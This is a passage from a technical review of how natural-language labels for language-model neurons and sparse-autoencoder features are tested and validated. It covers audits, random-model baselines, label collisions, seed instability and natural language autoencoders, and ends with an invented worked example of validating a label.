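The best-known test of the first inference concerned neurons. Bills and colleagues had published GPT-4's labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, along with the labels' simulation scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited a sample of 300 from the about 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8.

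The researchers treated each label as a set of words and phrases. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, and they recorded whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label. They then checked the test sentences by hand.

On average, neurons with top-scoring labels activated on 64% of the text that fit their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Within this top-scoring group, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored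 0.8.

According to Huang and colleagues, such labels could score so well because the test passages were too easy, as with the label "stop". Five passages activated the neuron strongly and five were random, and random passages seldom contain the cases that would show that a label is too broad.

Their second test was causal. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on the first prompt, record a neuron's activation, and set the neuron to that value while the model processes the second prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now complete the second prompt with 2001.

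The researchers applied this test to groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital. They chose which neurons to exchange by label, by how strongly their activations correlated with the relevant tokens, or at random. Neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones, except for those labelled as numbers, which did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by correlation did far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-2 XL therefore had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them.

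GPT-4 wrote the labels from activating text, so they describe only which inputs activate a neuron, and an intervention on the neuron doesn't test that. Even as descriptions of inputs, though, the labels had low precision and recall. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to label. Huang and colleagues found no task on which exchanging one neuron changed the answer, and they suggest that groups of neurons represent concepts together.

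Ablations of SAE features partly answer this second objection. Liu and Deng's ablations changed the logits of the predicted tokens far more than their controls did. But Liu and Deng chose those features for their readable token lists, not for high scores on activating text. In the Gemma-2-9B layer where researchers had both fuzzing and intervention scores, the two were slightly negatively correlated. A high score on activating text is therefore poor evidence of an effect on the output.

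The audit also found that many labels were too vague to test properly. It's unclear, for example, whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be other Italian dishes or pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. This would work well for Arabic script, but it's hard to see how to write a short program that detects sarcasm.

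### High scores for models that have learned nothing

Features of an untrained model should score badly if a label's score reflects what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of activations from each trained and random version of a model, sampled 100 features per SAE, and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and evaluate the labels.

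| Version of the model | Fuzzing scores | Variety of tokens that activate a feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | High | Increases in later layers |
| Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Close to the trained model's, especially in larger models | Low, with no such increase |
| Weights as they were before training | Close to the trained model's, especially in larger models | Low, with no such increase |
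| Trained weights, but a new random embedding for every token | Near chance | High in every layer |

The scores of the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues retested two of the models with SAEs trained on a billion tokens and got similar results.

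The scores can be high because text itself is sparse. Any particular word is rare, and a random network doesn't destroy this structure. Suppose that the input vector is

$$x = zD + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ records which few properties are present, the rows of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$xW = z(DW) + \varepsilon W$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are present, so an SAE can still find them. Real transformers also contain nonlinearities. Heap and colleagues ran small simulations in which random networks seemed to preserve the sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which explanation is right for transformers.

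The best reply is that features of a random model mostly respond to single tokens. One feature of the untrained Pythia-6.9B activated on "trainers" in all three of its listed passages, which were about tennis, training equipment and Asics shoes. Llama's label began with "people who train others" and went on to units of measurement and acronyms. By contrast, a feature in the trained model activated on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and its label concerned economics and business. This feature might also respond mainly to a word, so the examples are suggestive at best.

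Heap and colleagues use the variety of tokens that activate a feature as a rough measure of its abstractness. They calculate each token's share of the feature's total activation across the passages that activate it most strongly, then compute the entropy of these shares, much as Liu and Deng did for output tokens. A feature that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$.

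Entropy is useful only alongside the label's score. In the last row of the table, features have high entropy because they activate on many unrelated tokens. In the random models, features that activated on more tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained Pythia-6.9B also had features that activated on many tokens and had accurate labels. High entropy and a high score together are better evidence of a learned concept than either alone. But low entropy doesn't rule out learning. A feature that activates on "bank" only when it means the side of a river has an entropy of 0, although the model must use context to distinguish this meaning from others.

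A high average score isn't evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. But these results don't imply that labels for trained models are false, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they do. The label "the word 'trainers'" would be an accurate claim about a feature's inputs even in an untrained model.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and restricts the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder rows stay at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder row can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder columns stay random and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

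The headline result is that these restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones. For features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o mini's labels had an average accuracy of 0.90 with a fully trained SAE and 0.88 with the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the abstract). The test used 200 features and equal numbers of active and inactive passages. On other measures, the same kind of SAE gave these results:

| SAE | Explained variance | Classifying text with one feature | Editing facts |
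| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

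No single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every measure. The abstract compares the trained SAE with the random decoder on classification (0.69) and with the soft-frozen one on editing (0.73). In the appendix's significance tests, which cover three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so some of the non-significant differences may also be real.

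The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A row of length 1 with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$, so the row can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that the model really uses. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers are right that a row can't point almost exactly at an arbitrary target under this constraint, but it can still learn a good deal. At a stricter limit of 0.95, the classification and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, and a row could still reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a learned direction.

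For labels based on activating text, the random encoder is the most relevant comparison. The encoder determines when a feature activates, and in the other two versions it learns freely, so their high label scores are not surprising. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. That is much worse than the soft-frozen average of 0.88, but it shows that a randomly chosen direction sometimes has a usable label. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could also sometimes label random directions in BERT.

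The paper's experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The known directions were random and activated independently, which is unlikely in a language model. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its restricted versions came about as close to the trained version as those of the other designs did.

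The researchers suggest using these baselines to test newly proposed SAEs, since an SAE that clearly beats them would give better evidence of having learned something. They describe their results as a critique of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### One label for many features

An accurate label can still fail to identify a feature if it describes others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a public set of expert-written labels for 722 features of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels. One label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other.

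McCann calculates how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If there are $N$ features and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, the label provides on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. The first term is the information needed to identify one feature out of $N$. The second is what remains unknown after reading the label.

Suppose three of four features are labelled "plural nouns" and the fourth is labelled "verbs". Identifying one of four features takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The label "verbs" identifies its feature exactly, while "plural nouns" leaves three candidates, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. Three of the four features have that label, so the average uncertainty is $0.75 \times 1.58 \approx 1.19$ bits, and the labels provide $2 - 1.19 = 0.81$ bits. If each label applied to two features, they would provide exactly 1 bit,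 and four different labels would provide all 2 bits.

The labels provide 6.65 (70%) of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely candidates ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$).

These figures need some caution because the data combine two models and many layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features, for example, come from 18 places. A feature's number and layer normally appear next to its label, so nobody has to identify it from the label alone. When the models are taken separately, the labels provide 62% of the information needed to identify a feature in Gemma and 81% in Pythia. Knowing the location doesn't always help, though, since all ten features labelled "she" came from the same place in one model.

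McCann's stated counts also don't add up. The paper lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which should leave 746, not the stated 722. If the missing 24 all had unique labels, the share of features with a shared label would fall only to about 79%, so the error has little effect on the main finding.

The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because most of the common labels concern grammatical number or gender, and features from such a narrow area are more likely to share a label than features drawn from a whole dictionary. But the calculation probably also understates the problem, because it counts two labels as different unless they are identical, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) don't collide. McCann expects automatic labels to collide more often than human ones but hasn't tested this. Long automatic labels might rarely match word for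 word and still be just as vague.

A label shared by several features can be true of all of them. A model might represent plural nouns in several layers as it passes the information along, and McCann accepts that some shared labels are harmless for this reason. Others hide real differences between features. The experts' notes on some of the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text or several languages, which the short label leaves out. The sentence "the model uses the plural-nouns feature" is then ambiguous, even though the label is accurate.

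### Scoring a label against similar features

Detection can't reveal a collision, because each test involves only one feature. If two features activate on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with its closest neighbours:

1. Find the $k$ features whose activations overlap most with those of feature $f$.
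2. For each neighbour $g$, collect pairs of passages. One passage in each pair, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Give a judge the label of $f$ and ask how likely each passage is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability.

The score is the average over the neighbours:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

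where $J$ is the judge's estimate. Suppose that $f$ activates on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" fits both passages, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" could score close to 1. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave both passages exactly the same probability would produce a score of 0. Counting ties as half would avoid this.

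With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, every feature needs 32 comparisons, which McCann estimates would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. The paper doesn't test the proposal on any features. A low score would be hard to interpret if two features differ only because of absorption, since the passages that separate them might be arbitrary exceptions with no sensible description.

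McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. For "plural nouns", which 101 features share, a score of 0.95 would drop to about 0.009. This seems too harsh, since the label is true of all 101 features, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to make each label unique.

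### Features that change with the random seed

Even an accurate and specific label may describe something that exists in only one SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder column and decoder row both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

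Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better labels, but some that didn't recur also scored well. For example, a label describing abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865, but the feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. The first label may accurately describe when its feature activates, but it doesn't show that the feature is a basic part of how Pythia works, because another SAE of the same quality might not contain it.

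Overlap depends on the SAE. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which fits Delisle and Tan's finding that such a penalty makes important features recur more often. Earlier studies reported over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

More training data also makes features more reproducible without reliably improving label scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a close match in the 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Label scores went up in some settings and down in others, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes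 scored higher than the 500-million-token one. A researcher who looked only at label scores could easily miss that most of the features had changed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best reply to the concern about seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the lower figures for Pythia and Llama, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and this test compared only decoder rows.

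Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the label, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Labels that describe fragments of words therefore deserve more suspicion than labels that describe phrases, at least in this model.

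Unstable features also seem to be different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE has three features with these decoder rows:

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

and a second SAE has

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

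Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a row in one set and a row in the other is 0.67, so no feature would count as shared with a cut-off of 0.7. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs also occupied much the same region, but the individual features didn't match.

This makes the instability less worrying for claims about the region as a whole, but it doesn't make the label of an individual unstable feature more reliable. As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

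### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The number of features a researcher chooses for an SAE affects which concepts get a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether reconstruction improved.

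Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 SAE was below 0.7 usually improved its reconstruction when added, so they carried information it lacked. Adding features above 0.7 usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's versions with these features improved reconstruction on average. The dividing line for Gemma Scope was 0.4, which suggests that overlap percentages based on a fixed cut-off of 0.7 depend partly on the model.

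Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active. Training rewards having fewer active features, so the larger SAE may learn "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" and have no feature for "blue".

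To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder rows of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". "Einstein" is still a good label for when the feature activates, but the feature isn't one of the model's smallest units of meaning. Ablating it to test what information the model stores about Einstein may also remove part of the model's representation of scientists or Germany.

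Leask and colleagues doubt that simply training larger SAEs will produce one correct set of features, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their example, "blue" has a feature of its own in the smaller dictionary, so a study of colours would use that one, while a search for blue squares would be easier in the larger one.

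## What independent validation of a label requires

A test of a label is independent if a mistake in the label would not also help the label to pass. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and a right label passes the test 90% of the time. If the test reuses much of the evidence that led to a wrong label, that label might pass 80% of the time, and passing would raise the chance that a label is right to only 53%. If a wrong label would pass 10% of the time, passing would raise that chance to 90%.

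Tests and labels can share at least five things:

| Shared with the labelling method | Mistake that can survive the test | More independent test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | The label fits the passages the explainer saw, but not the rest | New passages from the whole range of activations |
| Corpus | A topic that is common in the corpus looks like the cause of the activation | Text from a different source |
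| Explainer model | The judge reads a vague phrase the same way as the explainer | A judge from another model family, or a person |
| Decoder row | The tokens fit the row, but not the text that activates the feature or the model's final output | New text for an input claim, ablation for an output claim |
| Researcher's expectation | The researcher reinterprets the label to fit whatever happens | A prediction written down before the test |

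### Why a second token list adds little

Someone who has labelled a feature from its logit-lens tokens might check the label by ranking tokens by their cosine similarity to the decoder row. Apart from normalisation, this second score is

$$\cos(d_i, U_w) = \frac{d_i \cdot U_w}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert U_w \rVert}$$

The numerator is the logit-lens score, and $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the same for every token, so the two lists can differ only because the unembedding columns have different lengths. They will usually support the same label, whether or not it is right.

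Steering is also only partly independent of a token list. The tokens at the top of the list get the largest direct boost by construction, so only the response of later layers is new information.

Testing a feature on new text gives better evidence for a claim about which inputs activate it than examining its decoder row does, because the encoder column determines when the feature activates. The researcher should decide in advance which texts should activate the feature, what counts as active and which result would refute the label. Otherwise, if a feature labelled "refunds" activates on an invoice, the researcher can easily reinterpret the label as "payments" instead of counting the result against it.

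Choosing the best result after many tests causes a similar problem. If 20 wrong labels each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

### A close match that never activates

In a real language model, the true features aren't known, so labels can't be checked against them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network whose true features are known. It compresses 32 artificial properties into eight dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent 22 of the properties and dropped the ten least important.

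Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations. For each of the 22 properties, he found the feature whose decoder row was most similar to the property's true direction, and he counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a successful match. He then ran 500 inputs containing only that property and checked whether the matched feature activated.

In a deliberately poor SAE, which allowed 13 active features at a time, 17 of the 22 matched features never activated. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so by the usual geometric standard the SAE had found that property, but the feature was useless for detecting it. Bal attributes the inactivity to other features repeatedly taking the 13 places.

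The abstract describes this result as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 standard, but that figure is 17 of all 22 matched features, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. SAEs of this kind matched an average of only 11% of the properties at that standard.

A second run with stricter numerical settings gave very different rates. In the poor SAE, 18 of 22 features passed the standard, and three of those never activated. In a much better SAE, all 22 passed, but two of them never activated despite similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Bal attributes the changes to the new settings, but the jump from about 11% to about 82% is far larger than the variation between his original random seeds. The individual examples are therefore more informative than the percentages.

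The near-perfect matches arose because the network represented properties 1 and 8 by opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for both. Because SAE activations can't be negative, the feature activated on every input with property 1 and on none with property 8. Bal had ignored the sign when matching, as is common, so a cosine of −0.9997 counted as 0.9997. Checking the sign would have ruled out the feature as a detector of property 8 without running any inputs, but it would not necessarily have caught the match at 0.92.

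The same feature could still steer property 8. When Bal set the feature to a negative value, the property's output rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The feature can't take negative values by itself, so the result supports using its direction for steering but not using the feature as a detector.

Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight prompts that expressed each concept and eight that didn't. He took the difference between the average activations as the concept's direction and, because this is an estimate, lowered the standard for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features never activated on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. But one feature, number 14149, was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and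 law, so a search by direction alone would have returned the same feature for all eight.

### Models with known decision rules

A label can be accurate and still not help predict what a model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions with hidden rules. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those fields.

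GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool for the same inputs. It wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 new inputs. In one condition, the tool listed the most relevant Gemma Scope features with their automatic labels. The logit-lens condition used the model's residual vectors, not decoder rows.

Some models also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing fields that the rule didn't use. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions and, in the last column, an F1 score for identifying which fields the rule used. All values are percentages.

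| Extra information | Accuracy, models without explanations | Accuracy, models with false explanations | Fields identified, models without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features and labels | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 78.7 | 78.4 |

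The first row is the control, in which the ten examples alone gave 75.0% accuracy. The 74.9% from SAE labels is therefore not evidence that the labels helped. When models had been trained to explain themselves truthfully, asking them for the explanation gave 81.8%, more than any interpretability tool.

Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the tools' scores distinguished fields in the rule from the other fields. For the SAE, one measure summed the activations of features whose labels mentioned a field. The SAE scores were at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, while both gradient methods exceeded 0.79.

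The labels may still have been correct. Every input states the car's colour, so a feature correctly labelled "colours" could activate on all of them, whether or not the rule uses colour. The label would describe the input accurately without showing whether colour affected the decision.

The SAE condition also ranked features by their estimated effect on the decision, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that SAE features don't decompose the gradient well. The public SAEs also predate the fine-tuning, so they may have no features for what the model learned from it. In either case, the result is evidence against using these labels to predict decisions, but not evidence that the labels misdescribe their features.

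### Labels trained on activations or on other labels

Some newer methods train a language model to label a feature directly from its decoder row. *SAEExplainer* inserts the row into the explainer's residual stream and first trains the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia labels. The explainer then proposes several labels for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from each proposal, and the proposal's score is

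$$s(e) = \max_{t} a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. Two further rounds of training teach the explainer to prefer labels with higher scores.

These activations add evidence that was missing from the original labels, and they can expose mistakes. For example, two Neuronpedia labels were wrong, and text based on them did not activate their features. Text based on the corrected label for the Dart feature reached an activation of 135.5, while the highest value listed on Neuronpedia was 80.6. For the feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, text based on the corrected label reached 12.4, and the highest listed value was 3.0.

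The corrected labels need further tests. The Dart text contains "flutter", "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future" in one sentence, so we can't tell which of them activate the feature. The score is also the maximum over several texts, so a label can score well even if only one of its texts activates the feature. Like other generation scores, it doesn't measure recall.

Once the explainer has been trained on this score, similar tests are no longer fully independent, even on new features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of this training raised scores by 20.3 percentage points on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, which resembles the training score, and by 5 points on their output test.

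The output score is the more useful check because the training didn't directly reward it. *SAEExplainer* had the highest output score in five of six comparisons with other labelling methods. This is encouraging evidence that its labels describe output effects, although the explainer's input includes the same decoder row that the test uses for steering.

*SAEVerbalizer* also works from the decoder row, but it uses Neuronpedia labels both as training targets and in its main test. In that test, a judge decides whether each new label agrees with the feature's Neuronpedia label. The best version's labels matched for 56.1% of a strictly filtered sample of 1,000 features, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training.

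This agreement is some evidence for a label, because the new method works without the passages that Neuronpedia's explainer used. But it can't reveal mistakes common to Neuronpedia labels. If those labels tend to be too broad, the model learns to write broad labels and scores higher on agreement as a result. The filter also kept only features whose passages supported a coherent label, so agreement across the whole dictionary would probably be lower.

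A new label can disagree with Neuronpedia's and still be the better one. For feature 14949, Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new label is "forever". The new label fits the passages better because their strongest token was always "forever". According to the paper, agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct either, and the labels shouldn't be treated as verified without independent validation.

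### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026 to describe a model's activations in ordinary English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can recover the original vector. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

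$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstructed one and $\bar h$ the average activation. For three Claude models, the value was about 0.6 to 0.8.

These texts describe whole activations, so labelling an SAE feature takes an extra step. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes a small test on 40 features from layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B. The new method took the five passages that most activated each feature, verbalised the activation at each passage's strongest token, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the texts as a label. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote labels directly from the same five passages.

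The two kinds of label scored about the same, and both were close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On the embedding test, about 40% of the labels were more similar to inactive passages than to active ones. Even if both methods had scored well, their agreement would have been only weak evidence that the labels were right, because they used the same passages and the same explainer.

Each feature's label was based on its five strongest passages and tested on the sixth to fifteenth. The author concludes that this split was inadequate because such labels miss the weaker examples. For one feature, the direct label named the print-on-demand site Redbubble, and the new method's label described e-commerce guides. The top three passages were about Redbubble and the fourth read like text from an online honey shop, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth was an article about an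 Indian bandit.

A low score like this one could come from the labels, the features or the scoring. Including a few features with well-established labels, such as one for Arabic script, would have helped identify the cause. If those had also scored near chance, the problem would probably have been the scoring.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*: the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, so a text can succeed without being right about what the activation does. In their example, the text says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, so the second could be false, or could be replaced by a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class,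 without necessarily changing the score much.

Anthropic's own tests give this objection some support. Removing true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the context harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that reconstruction rewards closeness to the activation rather than truth as such. The tests covered only claims about the input text, so they provide no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

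This objection applies to reconstruction as a test, but other tests can still support a text. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the verbalizer's text indicated that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme. In a similar experiment, researchers edited a text to change which numbers it described as rewarded, and the model's answers changed accordingly. But Šekrst and Geld argue that such results don't show whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

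Detection has the same weakness. A label such as "apologies, where the model is softening bad news" could get a high score even if its second half were wrong.

### A worked validation

In an invented example, a feature's decoder row promotes "refund", "refunds", "reimburse" and "compensation", so a researcher first labels the feature "refunds". The researcher then runs the model on a corpus of product reviews and emails to customer service. An explainer reads 20 activating passages from across the range of activations and labels the feature "customer complaints demanding a refund".

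The tokens and passages seem to agree, but complaints are very common in this corpus. The researcher therefore collects 200 texts from other sources and writes down a prediction that the feature will activate only on complaints. The feature counts as active on a text if its activation on any token reaches 10% of its highest recorded value.

| New texts, 50 of each | Prediction | Texts that activate the feature |
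| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints about orders that never arrived | Active | 46 |
| Complaints about rude staff | Active | 6 |
| News reports of cancelled concerts with no refunds yet | Inactive | 41 |
| Refund policies | Inactive | 3 |

If the researcher had used only undelivered orders and refund policies, the prediction would have been right for 93 of 100 texts. With the other two groups included, it is right for only 108 of 200, or 54%. The near misses suggest a better label, "something paid for but not received".

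The researcher used these 200 texts to write the new label, so they can't also confirm it. The next test needs 50 new texts that fit the label and 50 new near misses, such as texts about parcels that arrived late or free gifts that never came. The researcher decides beforehand that the label passes if at least 80% of the first group and at most 20% of the second activate the feature. The feature activates on 44 of the first 50 and 4 of the second 50, so the label passes. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 76% to 94% for the first group and 3% to 19% for the second.

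To check specificity, the researcher randomly samples 100 passages that activate the feature from a general web corpus and mixes them with passages that don't. A reader who doesn't know which are which decides whether each fits the label. 72 of the activating passages fit. Many of the others activate the feature only weakly and concern different disputes about money, such as unpaid wages. The label should therefore say "mostly".

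Testing the output claim requires an ablation. The researcher takes the 44 new texts that fit the label and activated the feature, and appends "The company has offered customers a" to each. If the claim is correct, removing the feature at every position where it is active should lower the logit of "refund" relative to "discount". As a control, the researcher instead removes another feature that is active at the same positions and whose contribution has about the same norm.

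Removing the feature lowers the logit difference between "refund" and "discount" by 0.9 on average, and the change has the predicted sign in 39 of the 44 texts. Removing the control lowers the difference by 0.1. A drop of 0.9 cuts the odds of "refund" against "discount" by a factor of about 2.5. The drop predicted from the logit lens and the feature's activations was 2.4 logits, so later layers offset much of the direct effect.

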